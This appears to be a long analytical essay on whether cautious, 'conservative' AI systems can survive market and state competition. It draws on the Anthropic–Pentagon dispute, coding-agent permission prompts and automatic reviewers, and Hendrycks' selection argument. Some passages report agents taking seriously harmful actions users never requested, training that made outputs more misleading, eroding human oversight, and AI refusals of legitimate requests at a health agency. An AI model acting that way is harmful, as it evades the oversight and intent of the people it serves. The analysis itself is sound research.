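Many of these firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, 55.9% of businesses in the index paid for at least one AI service. If the figure was no higher in August, at least 43.8 + 39.8 − 55.9 = 27.7% paid both companies that month, or nearly two thirds of Anthropic's business customers. Customer counts can therefore miss work that firms move from one company to the other while still paying both, as they do among consumers.

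The index also counts firms rather than dollars spent. Ramp reports that the 1% of firms that spend most on AI supply the vast majority of the developers' business revenue. The median firm in this group spent $7,205 per employee in August. A firm with 1,000 employees spending at that rate would pay about $7.2 million a month, as much as 360,000 consumers on a $20 monthly plan. A few such firms could move a great deal of revenue between developers without changing the percentages in the table.

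The reasons these businesses give have little to do with how cautious the models are. Some told Ramp that they now make cheaper models the default for their staff because these perform well enough. Only 6.4% of the firms that spend on AI use a service that gives access to open models, and this probably overstates the use of open models, since the same services also sell closed ones. Few businesses, then, seem to be moving to models whose refusals they could train away. But payment records can't show whether any firm left Anthropic over refusals.

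### What the Pentagon demanded

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is much better evidence because both sides put their reasons in writing. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the department.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Its terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

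In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

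The first argument is about competence. The second is close to the reasoning of a conservative AI, since the action is novel and people have not decided whether they want it, although here the company, not the model, was holding back.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

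Amodei refused publicly on February 26, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ban and its cost

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury followed on Monday.

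OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Hegseth had required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts since January, so OpenAI presumably accepted some version of it. The agreement also reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a staff memo.

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they all remained in force. The disputed $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be about 20 times its annual value. Most of the potential loss was business with other customers. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying.

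Accounts differ on whether the department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that it did, but the government argued in Lin's court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin said Anthropic still had them because of her temporary order of March 26, which suspended the measures she was reviewing. According to the Sentinel Colorado, the administration responded to that order by clearing the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

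This is the clearest case so far of a powerful buyer penalising restraint, because the usual alternative explanations, price and quality, don't apply. The buyer had praised the product, there was no reported disagreement about price, and negotiations broke down over two restrictions.

The penalty went beyond an ordinary market choice, though. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government which finds a model unsuitable can simply decline to buy it. The market argument usually assumes that a cautious developer loses the users who dislike its caution, but a government can also make satisfied customers leave, which no consumer can do.

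### Two courts, two explanations

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the two courts that reviewed his decisions reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
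| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The case's bearing on competition depends on the department's motive, on which the courts disagree. If the appeals court is right, the department penalised the restraint itself. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only a contract by refusing quietly. Two facts support her view. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and the day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Even so, the dispute began with Anthropic's refusal, which a developer without restrictions would have had no reason to make.

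Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

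On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. Since 2018 the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases.

Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. After seeing this, other developers may accept the clause without contesting it, and outsiders would not know they had considered refusing.

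### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were only written promises by the department not to use Claude for certain purposes. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's version of Claude and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Anthropic also could not change a model or shut it down after delivering it.

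When caution is built into the model, the system itself declines requests. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on such refusals in its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might stop unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

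The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so it naturally asks questions that would look alarming coming from a member of the public. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the agency's access, and Lin found no sign that it was dissatisfied with the result. In another case, limits that had never blocked a request led to a ban.

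A buyer can read a contract to learn what it prohibits, but a conservative AI's caution would be in the model, so the department's worry about unexpected stops would apply to it more strongly. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that sided with the government, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander would face more uncertainty with a system that might stop because the next step of a plan was too novel. Testing would help less than usual, because a conservative AI abstains in situations that nobody has met before.

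A conservative AI might also be easier to accept because it asks its user, not its developer, to decide. Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto, and the department said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time when they needed an exception. If the system asked the officer instead, the decision would stay with the officer, just as the city's AI describes predicted votes to the city government and not to its developer. No company would hold a veto, though the officer would still lose time answering.

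### Gains elsewhere

Anthropic grew quickly while it was fighting the government. In Axios' report, its share of businesses overtook OpenAI's in April, less than two months after the ban. Consumers also reacted in its favour, sending Claude to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after OpenAI announced its agreement. In court, the government itself pointed to the rise in Anthropic's valuation.

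The government also kept asking for Anthropic's technology. By April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers defended the designation while officials were still working out how to adopt the model to counter cyber threats. Some parts of the government evidently did not think Anthropic's restrictions outweighed the model's abilities.

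Little of this growth can be confidently credited to restraint. Anthropic had already gained 2.8 percentage points among businesses in January, one of its largest monthly increases up to then, and subscriptions were rising before the ban. Between April and August, OpenAI's share rose by 7.5 points and Anthropic's by 9.4, so businesses were not leaving OpenAI in large numbers over its agreement. The growth does show that a developer can refuse its most powerful customer and still gain customers elsewhere, at least if its models are among the best.

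Subscriptions bought out of goodwill could not easily have covered the full penalty. Anthropic would have needed about 8.3 million extra subscribers at $20 a month to replace $2 billion a year. It didn't need them because Lin suspended the broadest measures after less than a month. A cautious developer with weaker models, or one in a country where courts don't overrule the government, might not have survived making the same refusal.

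## Agents that act without asking

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, on a computer or in a user's accounts, and some stop to ask for approval. A conservative AI would do the same, so people's reactions to these agents are more relevant evidence than their reactions to chatbots that refuse requests. Today's agents mostly pause before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending the 4,000 letters ending garage leases, and rarely because the value of a step is unclear. But both kinds of pause inconvenience the user in a similar way, since the work waits until they answer.

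### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is an agent's request for the user to approve a step, such as running a command, spending money or sending an email. For example, a coding agent repairing a broken program might ask the programmer before each step, which could be editing a file, running the program or downloading a missing component. The programmer can answer each time or give blanket approval, which means approving all steps, or all steps of a certain type, in advance.

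Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before changing any file or running any command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this as a safe default that made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that frequent prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but this took effort to set up. They could also turn off every prompt with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag.

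OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent approval prompts pushed users into a mode with no checks, and that an automatic reviewer reduced stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

### Blanket approval and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main study of how blanket approval changes with experience. It covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and measures the share of sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval. Blockchain News reports that new users gave full blanket approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. It also reports that the share of turns (the agent's work in response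 to one message) in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

Part of the rise in blanket approval may have occurred because Claude Code asked about everything by default at the time, and users who preferred fewer prompts had to find the setting first. The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes this caveat. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. If those who distrust agents give up early, the average rate of blanket approval rises even if nobody changes their habits.

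Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The two rates are also hard to compare, because users who approve each step can object by refusing a prompt, while users who have given blanket approval can object only by interrupting. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore replace earlier refusals at the prompt. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though the agent may have needed less correction.

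The longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September and early January, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. The growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that users came to trust the agent gradually and gave it less freedom than it could handle.

By the summer, many users had gone further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these figures:

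| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Command-line users who had written a rule approving some commands in advance, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts turned off | 25% |

The rules are often very broad. Five percent allow any command, and another 43% allow the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those with rules, so between about 24% and 48% of users had approved almost everything. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

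### How much oversight the prompts provided

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who rejects all 10, and another 20 for ordinary reasons, still approves 97%.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's steps, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

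The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people probably do better with their own files. Anthropic also wanted to justify a product change. But the gap is large, and data from real use provides some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

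If these results are roughly right, many users who turned off prompts gave up less protection than it seems. They also gained some productivity, since users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes. If prompts explain the whole difference, approving every step reduces a programmer's output by a fifth (1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2). The true reduction is probably smaller, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to try auto mode.

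On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other apps. The reviewing system targets steps that are irreversible or destructive, or that affect something outside the user's own environment, so auto mode is a working example of concentrating caution on a few actions. When the reviewer blocks a step, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

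### Agents with access to personal accounts

A coding agent mostly changes files, and programmers usually keep old versions of them. OpenClaw, Dots and Muse also use their users' email, calendars and payment cards, where a mistake can reach other people within seconds.

Muse has by far the largest published user count. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each user's agent works in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) says it can order groceries or phone customer service. Meta released it to adults in September 2026. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026). That is roughly one person in 40 after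 six weeks. The number of accounts shows how many people were willing to try an agent, but not how many let it spend money without checking.

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. A dot works continuously and can act before its user asks, but purchases need the user's approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and confirm the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Users can also approve emails before a dot sends them, according to *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (KBY Technologies).

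OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, which makes its users harder to count. It is also the most permissive by default. The settings below come from the developers' documentation, including OpenAI's *Permission modes* for Codex and the project page of ZeroClaw, an agent similar to OpenClaw.

| Agent | Default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code until August 2026 | Asks before every file change and command |
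| Claude Code since then, individual and team plans | An automatic reviewer checks steps and blocks risky ones |
| Codex | Works freely in the project's folder, asks before using the internet or leaving the folder |
| Dots | Asks before every purchase |
| ZeroClaw | Asks before medium-risk steps, blocks high-risk ones |
| OpenClaw, on the user's own machine | Runs commands without asking |

OpenClaw calls its no-approval setting "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* stated that this was "now the default", which implies that an earlier version was stricter. YOLO mode was still the default in November. Users can instead choose a preset named "cautious", in which the agent asks before running any command that isn't on an approved list.

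There is little sign that accidents have led developers to bring back permission prompts. OpenClaw did not return to asking by default between April and November, despite any accidents its users had. Anthropic justified its own change by citing approval fatigue and test results. Auto mode prevented all three incidents Anthropic describes, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Anthropic also made the reviewer stricter in places. For example, before a command that could erase unsaved work, the reviewer now receives information about what would be lost. This looks like a response to a known type of accident, and it adds protection without another prompt for the user.

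Outsiders have so far had more visible influence on the personal agents. KBY Technologies reports that Britain's data protection regulator got OpenAI and Meta to agree to voluntary monitoring when their agents reached the country. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the check on every purchase as part of a system built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which have their own reasons to avoid disputed payments. Some retailers ban agents altogether. One person quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026) tried to have ChatGPT cancel a phone subscription, but a website's defences against automated visitors blocked the agent.

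### Do users want convenience or see little risk?

Blanket approval may have spread because users trade oversight for convenience as soon as a product lets them. Or users may relax oversight only where mistakes are minor or reversible. The competitiveness objection is much stronger under the first explanation. If users still want to be asked when a mistake would be serious, a conservative AI that rarely asked otherwise would be far less likely to lose them to a rival that never asks.

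The broad permission rules that users write in Claude Code are the best evidence that they skip approval prompts for convenience. A rule that allows any Python program covers deleting a customer database as well as adding up a column of numbers, so people who write such rules have not separated minor mistakes from serious ones by type of command. They may have done so by project, keeping prompts on for a company's live website and off for a hobby project, but Anthropic's figures don't show what the agent could reach in each session.

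The best evidence that users care about the stakes is how they respond to plans. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything. However, users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and they can find a plan clumsy without thinking it dangerous.

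Individual accounts also suggest that people give agents more freedom on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to checking each step when the agent comments on colleagues' work in his name. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, the reviewer is happy for an agent to find a cheaper internet provider but not to sign her up with one. These are only two people, and one of them appears in Anthropic's marketing.

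Dots requires approval for purchases, which fits this pattern, but users can't turn the requirement off, so it isn't evidence of what they want. This may change, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchasing over time. If users become able to turn off approval, the share who do will be strong evidence of what they want. Suppose 60% of users let an agent edit documents without asking. If they care only about convenience, close to 60% should also let it pay without asking. If only 6% do, most of those users are distinguishing between minor and serious mistakes.

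ChatGPT's settings for connected accounts could already provide similar data. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists one option that makes the assistant ask before reading anything and another that lets it read freely but makes it ask before making changes. OpenAI could publish how many people choose each option, and whether experienced users relax the approval requirement for changes as much as the one for reading.

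Data on what users do after accidents would also help. If people who lose files or money turn the prompts back on for good, they had probably misjudged the risk. If they turn the prompts off again within a week, convenience is the better explanation. Finally, a developer could randomly assign different defaults to new users. Many people never change a default, so the rise of auto mode since August reflects Anthropic's choice at least as much as its customers' preferences.

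### When the model decides to ask

Nearly all of this evidence concerns permission prompts that the product imposes, whereas a conservative AI would decide for itself when to ask. Claude Code's old default, for example, made it ask about every command, no matter how likely the user was to approve.

According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Anthropic's study found that Claude Code stops on its own to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. Users can't turn these questions off with a permission setting, though they can tell the model to make its best guess. If users found the questions as tiresome as permission prompts, developers would have good reason to train models to ask less. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable model could still ask often.

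Nobody has published data on whether users who get more questions from an agent before it acts use it less. The method Kireyev applied to refusals might work here, since the same model given the same task will sometimes ask and sometimes go ahead. A researcher could compare how often users who were asked and users who weren't come back the next day.

Developers have handed most permission prompts to an automatic reviewer, but this would work less well for a conservative AI. A reviewer can judge whether a command would delete a database or make a document public. It can't decide a question like the one about predicted votes, so someone in the city government still has to answer, and the less cautious rival saves that time.

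On the other hand, a conservative AI should ask fewer questions, since it goes ahead with familiar work. The question about predicted votes might be the only one that month, so the person answering would not have clicked through 50 routine prompts beforehand. They may still miss the problem, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But the testers were looking at a line of code in the middle of other work. A proposal to abolish council elections would look much more like a plan, and Claude Code's users often reject plans.

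## Whether the record carries over to a conservative superintelligence

Even a perfect record of today's market would show only how people treat today's assistants. It is evidence that a conservative superintelligence would be uncompetitive only if the same forces will act on far more capable systems. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the most general reason to expect this, and philosophers and biologists have since debated his argument.

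### Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection can occur outside biology. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds.

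Selection could act on conservatism too. Only some systems would abstain in unclear cases, new versions would mostly inherit the habit, and developers might copy the abstaining systems less often. A small disadvantage would then compound. El and Zou trained a model on simulated customers and found that human participants preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The training also raised the share of misleading descriptions from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the two models started out equally common and developers copied each in proportion to its wins, the ratio of trained to untrained copies would grow by a factor of 520/405, or about 1.28, in each generation. The trained model would make up 78% of all copies after five generations and 92% after ten.

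Competition has already removed one safety property, transparency, from most of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself by playing millions of games. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions are much harder to understand. Hendrycks observes that developers gave up transparency because opaque systems performed better. The gain in performance was enormous, though, so the case shows what happens to a safety property that greatly limits performance, but it is weak evidence about one that limits performance only slightly.

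Hendrycks also expects human oversight to fade gradually. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and then drops the checks to save time. Users of coding agents increasingly give them blanket approval, which looks much like the beginning of this process.

### Breeders and wild animals

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an early reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls for a formal model. It argues that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few employers want ruthless assistants.

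The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, develop this into the main criticism of Hendrycks. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. Wild animals that compete for food and mates tend to become selfish, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison for AI because companies decide which systems to build and release. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will become submissive and sycophantic because people select it for usefulness. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* adds that an animal must survive to pass anything on, whereas developers choose a model's parameters and training methods by how well they perform a task.

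This is a good reply to the claim that competition will make AIs selfish, but it only weakly answers the competitiveness objection. An AI doesn't have to be selfish to displace a conservative one. An obedient system that introduces predicted votes as soon as the city government asks for the best plan is thoroughly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich accept that everything depends on what the breeders want, and that a domesticated military AI could be very dangerous. If people select AIs for pleasing them, a system that sometimes holds back from doing what they ask may well be at a disadvantage.

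*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. It warns that hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all select open-weight models for traits the original developer tried to remove. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners had different aims and produced many varieties. By the same reasoning, varied buyers would probably leave some room for a conservative AI, but they would also make it almost certain that somebody breeds a permissive one.

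In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward behaviour for thousands of years. The limits of testing matter for conservatism because a conservative AI would seldom need to abstain. Buyers who had never seen it abstain could hardly reward or punish the habit, and a developer might train it away without noticing.

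### When one permissive system is enough

A conservative AI could keep most of its users and still fail to protect anyone. If 95% of superintelligent systems are conservative but a single permissive one can cause irreversible harm, the conservative ones protect people only if they can stop it. This version of the competitiveness objection would hold even if no user ever left a cautious assistant, so evidence about refusals and subscriptions has no bearing on it.

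Hendrycks suggests a defence he calls an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs would cooperate to restrain any that try to seize power, much as people band together against a would-be dictator. This works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Boudry also expects obedient AIs to hunt down dangerous ones, and compares the contest to the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. But defenders have had time to learn from each new virus, and they might not get that chance with some harms from a superintelligence.

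Conservative systems would need enough combined power to contain the others, and a large market share helps only to the extent that it gives them that power. Restraint might not weaken them much as defenders, because many defensive actions, such as repairing a security flaw or disconnecting a hijacked server, are familiar and almost everyone would approve of them. A conservative AI could take these actions without asking for permission.

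### Who pays for the harm

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Externalities matter here because buyers have the most reason to reject caution when its absence will hurt someone else.

Suppose a company can choose between two AI agents. The cautious one costs $10 more per task because employees have to answer its questions. The permissive one has a one in 1,000 chance per task of causing $50,000 in damage, an expected loss of $50. If the company bears all the damage, the cautious agent saves it $40 per task. If 90% of the damage falls on other people, the company's expected loss is only $5, and the permissive agent is $5 cheaper for the company. The permissive agent still costs the company and those other people a combined $40 more per task.

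The history of dangerous technologies fits this pattern fairly well. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed. Airline customers fly on the planes themselves, so they have good reason to avoid a careless airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight in 1988 exposed security failures that led to costly settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. People who live near a nuclear reactor may have no say in who runs it, so its safety depends more on regulators. Hendrycks credits regulators with much of the improvement in aviation too, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years.

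Tsoy's model of firms that rent a chatbot also fits this pattern. But it leaves out companies that use AI to drive their competitors out of business, and if the objection is right, something similar would happen.

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause might not be enough to stop them from racing. In some analyses of Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, players who had fallen behind took more risks even though they alone would bear any setback. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three motives for racing: impatience for the benefits, disregard for danger to others, and the desire to arrive before rivals. Full liability would address only the second.

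Many of the actions on which a conservative AI would abstain have large externalities. For example, city officials would choose whether to introduce predicted votes, but all the residents would live with the result, including children too young to object. The competitiveness objection is stronger when the people who choose the AI are not the people who live with its decisions. The record from chatbots provides little evidence about such cases, because a user who gets a violent story usually harms nobody.

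### Mistaken refusals and real abstentions

Many complaints about today's assistants concern over-refusals, most of which a more capable system could avoid. This makes user migration weaker evidence about a conservative superintelligence, but it doesn't answer the competitiveness objection, which concerns a system that abstains when it is supposed to.

More capability may even make justified abstentions more common. If asked to redesign a city, today's assistants will mostly suggest things other cities have done. A superintelligence would search far more options, and more of the best-scoring ones would probably be novel. It could predict very accurately what the residents would say about each one. But the residents may not yet have an opinion about predicted votes, and if they don't, the superintelligence can't discover one, however intelligent it is.

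Refusing to write a story also differs from abstaining from a novel, irreversible action. A user who wanted the story can get it elsewhere in a minute, at almost no risk. A city government may be glad that an AI asked before abolishing elections, just as users of coding agents reject far more plans than permission prompts. Data on refused stories are therefore weak evidence of how buyers would treat a conservative AI.

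This doesn't clearly weaken the objection itself. A reader who is refused a story loses an evening's entertainment, but buyers who give up the best plan for a city could lose much more, so they would have a stronger reason to leave. Their decision would depend on whether they fear the plan more than they want its benefits, and few people have had to make that choice.

Developers' behaviour is hard to extrapolate for the same reason. They have relaxed rules on fiction and political topics to satisfy users who pay about $20 a month, and a superintelligence would put far more money and power at stake. But relaxing those rules carried little risk. As models became more capable of helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic tightened its rules on that subject.

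### States, developers and AIs as selectors

A government, a developer or an AI, rather than subscribers, may decide which superintelligence spreads, and each might care about different things.

Governments can push developers towards more caution or less. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows how much pressure a state can put on a developer that insists on limits, while regulators elsewhere require more caution than customers do. War is probably the worst case for a conservative AI. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AIs more autonomy, and certain defeat if they don't while the enemy does. If autonomy would prevent defeat, accepting the risk minimises their expected loss unless they consider losing control more than ten times as bad as losing the war. They may also ignore the harm to neutral countries, which is another externality.

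Developers choose which systems to use in their own research before any customer sees them. A developer in a hurry might prefer a system that doesn't stop to ask. But a developer worried about losing control of its laboratory could prefer a conservative one, even if its customers would not.

If AIs come to design their successors, they could also do the selecting. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. Boudry and Friederich think that a self-improving AI would plan its own development according to explicit criteria instead of leaving it to blind competition. A conservative AI would presumably treat a successor without its restraint as novel and of unclear value, and ask before building it. Conservatism might then persist for many generations even without market demand for it.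 A permissive AI would have no such reason to build restraint into its successors.

All of this weakens the evidence from consumers, because their choices reveal little about what generals, laboratories or machines would choose. The objection could become stronger or weaker depending on who is choosing.

### When competition stops

A large lead, regulation or an agreement between rivals could suspend competition. Unlike the doubts about refusals, this possibility weakens the objection itself, because a conservative AI can't be outcompeted while competition is suspended, however many people have left cautious chatbots. Hendrycks expects competition to favour dangerous systems but accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent this, and cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as earlier examples of coordination.

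Some of the leading rivals now say they want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon supported this. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do it. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

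Companies may keep racing even if they want to slow down. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by slowing down alone. Even safety research that advances at almost the maximum speed of development doesn't rule this out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which companies race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain, because a company can't easily tell whether its rival is keeping to an agreement.

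An agreement on pace would also leave some competition in place. Companies that release new models half as often could still win customers with a system that never stops to ask. To protect a conservative AI directly, an agreement or law would have to require AI systems to abstain.

The effect of a large lead depends on which developer has it. A leading developer whose AI is conservative can take the extra months that caution requires. If the leader's AI is permissive, the lead also ends competition, but no conservative system is left to benefit.

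### Systems that are hard to replace

Users can easily switch between chatbots of similar ability, so small annoyances can make them leave. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once and that new models reached a stable level of use within weeks. But the models weren't perfect substitutes. Some new releases mostly took demand from rivals while others mostly attracted new users, and Fradkin concludes that providers can keep some power over prices.

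A superintelligence might be much harder to replace than today's assistants. If one system had run a city's permits, budget and records for ten years, removing it could disrupt every department, so officials who found its questions irritating would probably keep it anyway. Hendrycks warns of the same problem, that an AI tightly integrated into daily operations is difficult to shut down.

If switching were very difficult, a conservative AI that was already in place would be harder to displace. But the first choice would also matter much more. A conservative AI that arrived six months late might find that most cities had already committed to a rival, and those cities might not switch even after a serious accident. In the earlier model of two services, users would move more slowly in both directions, so the starting shares would matter for much longer.

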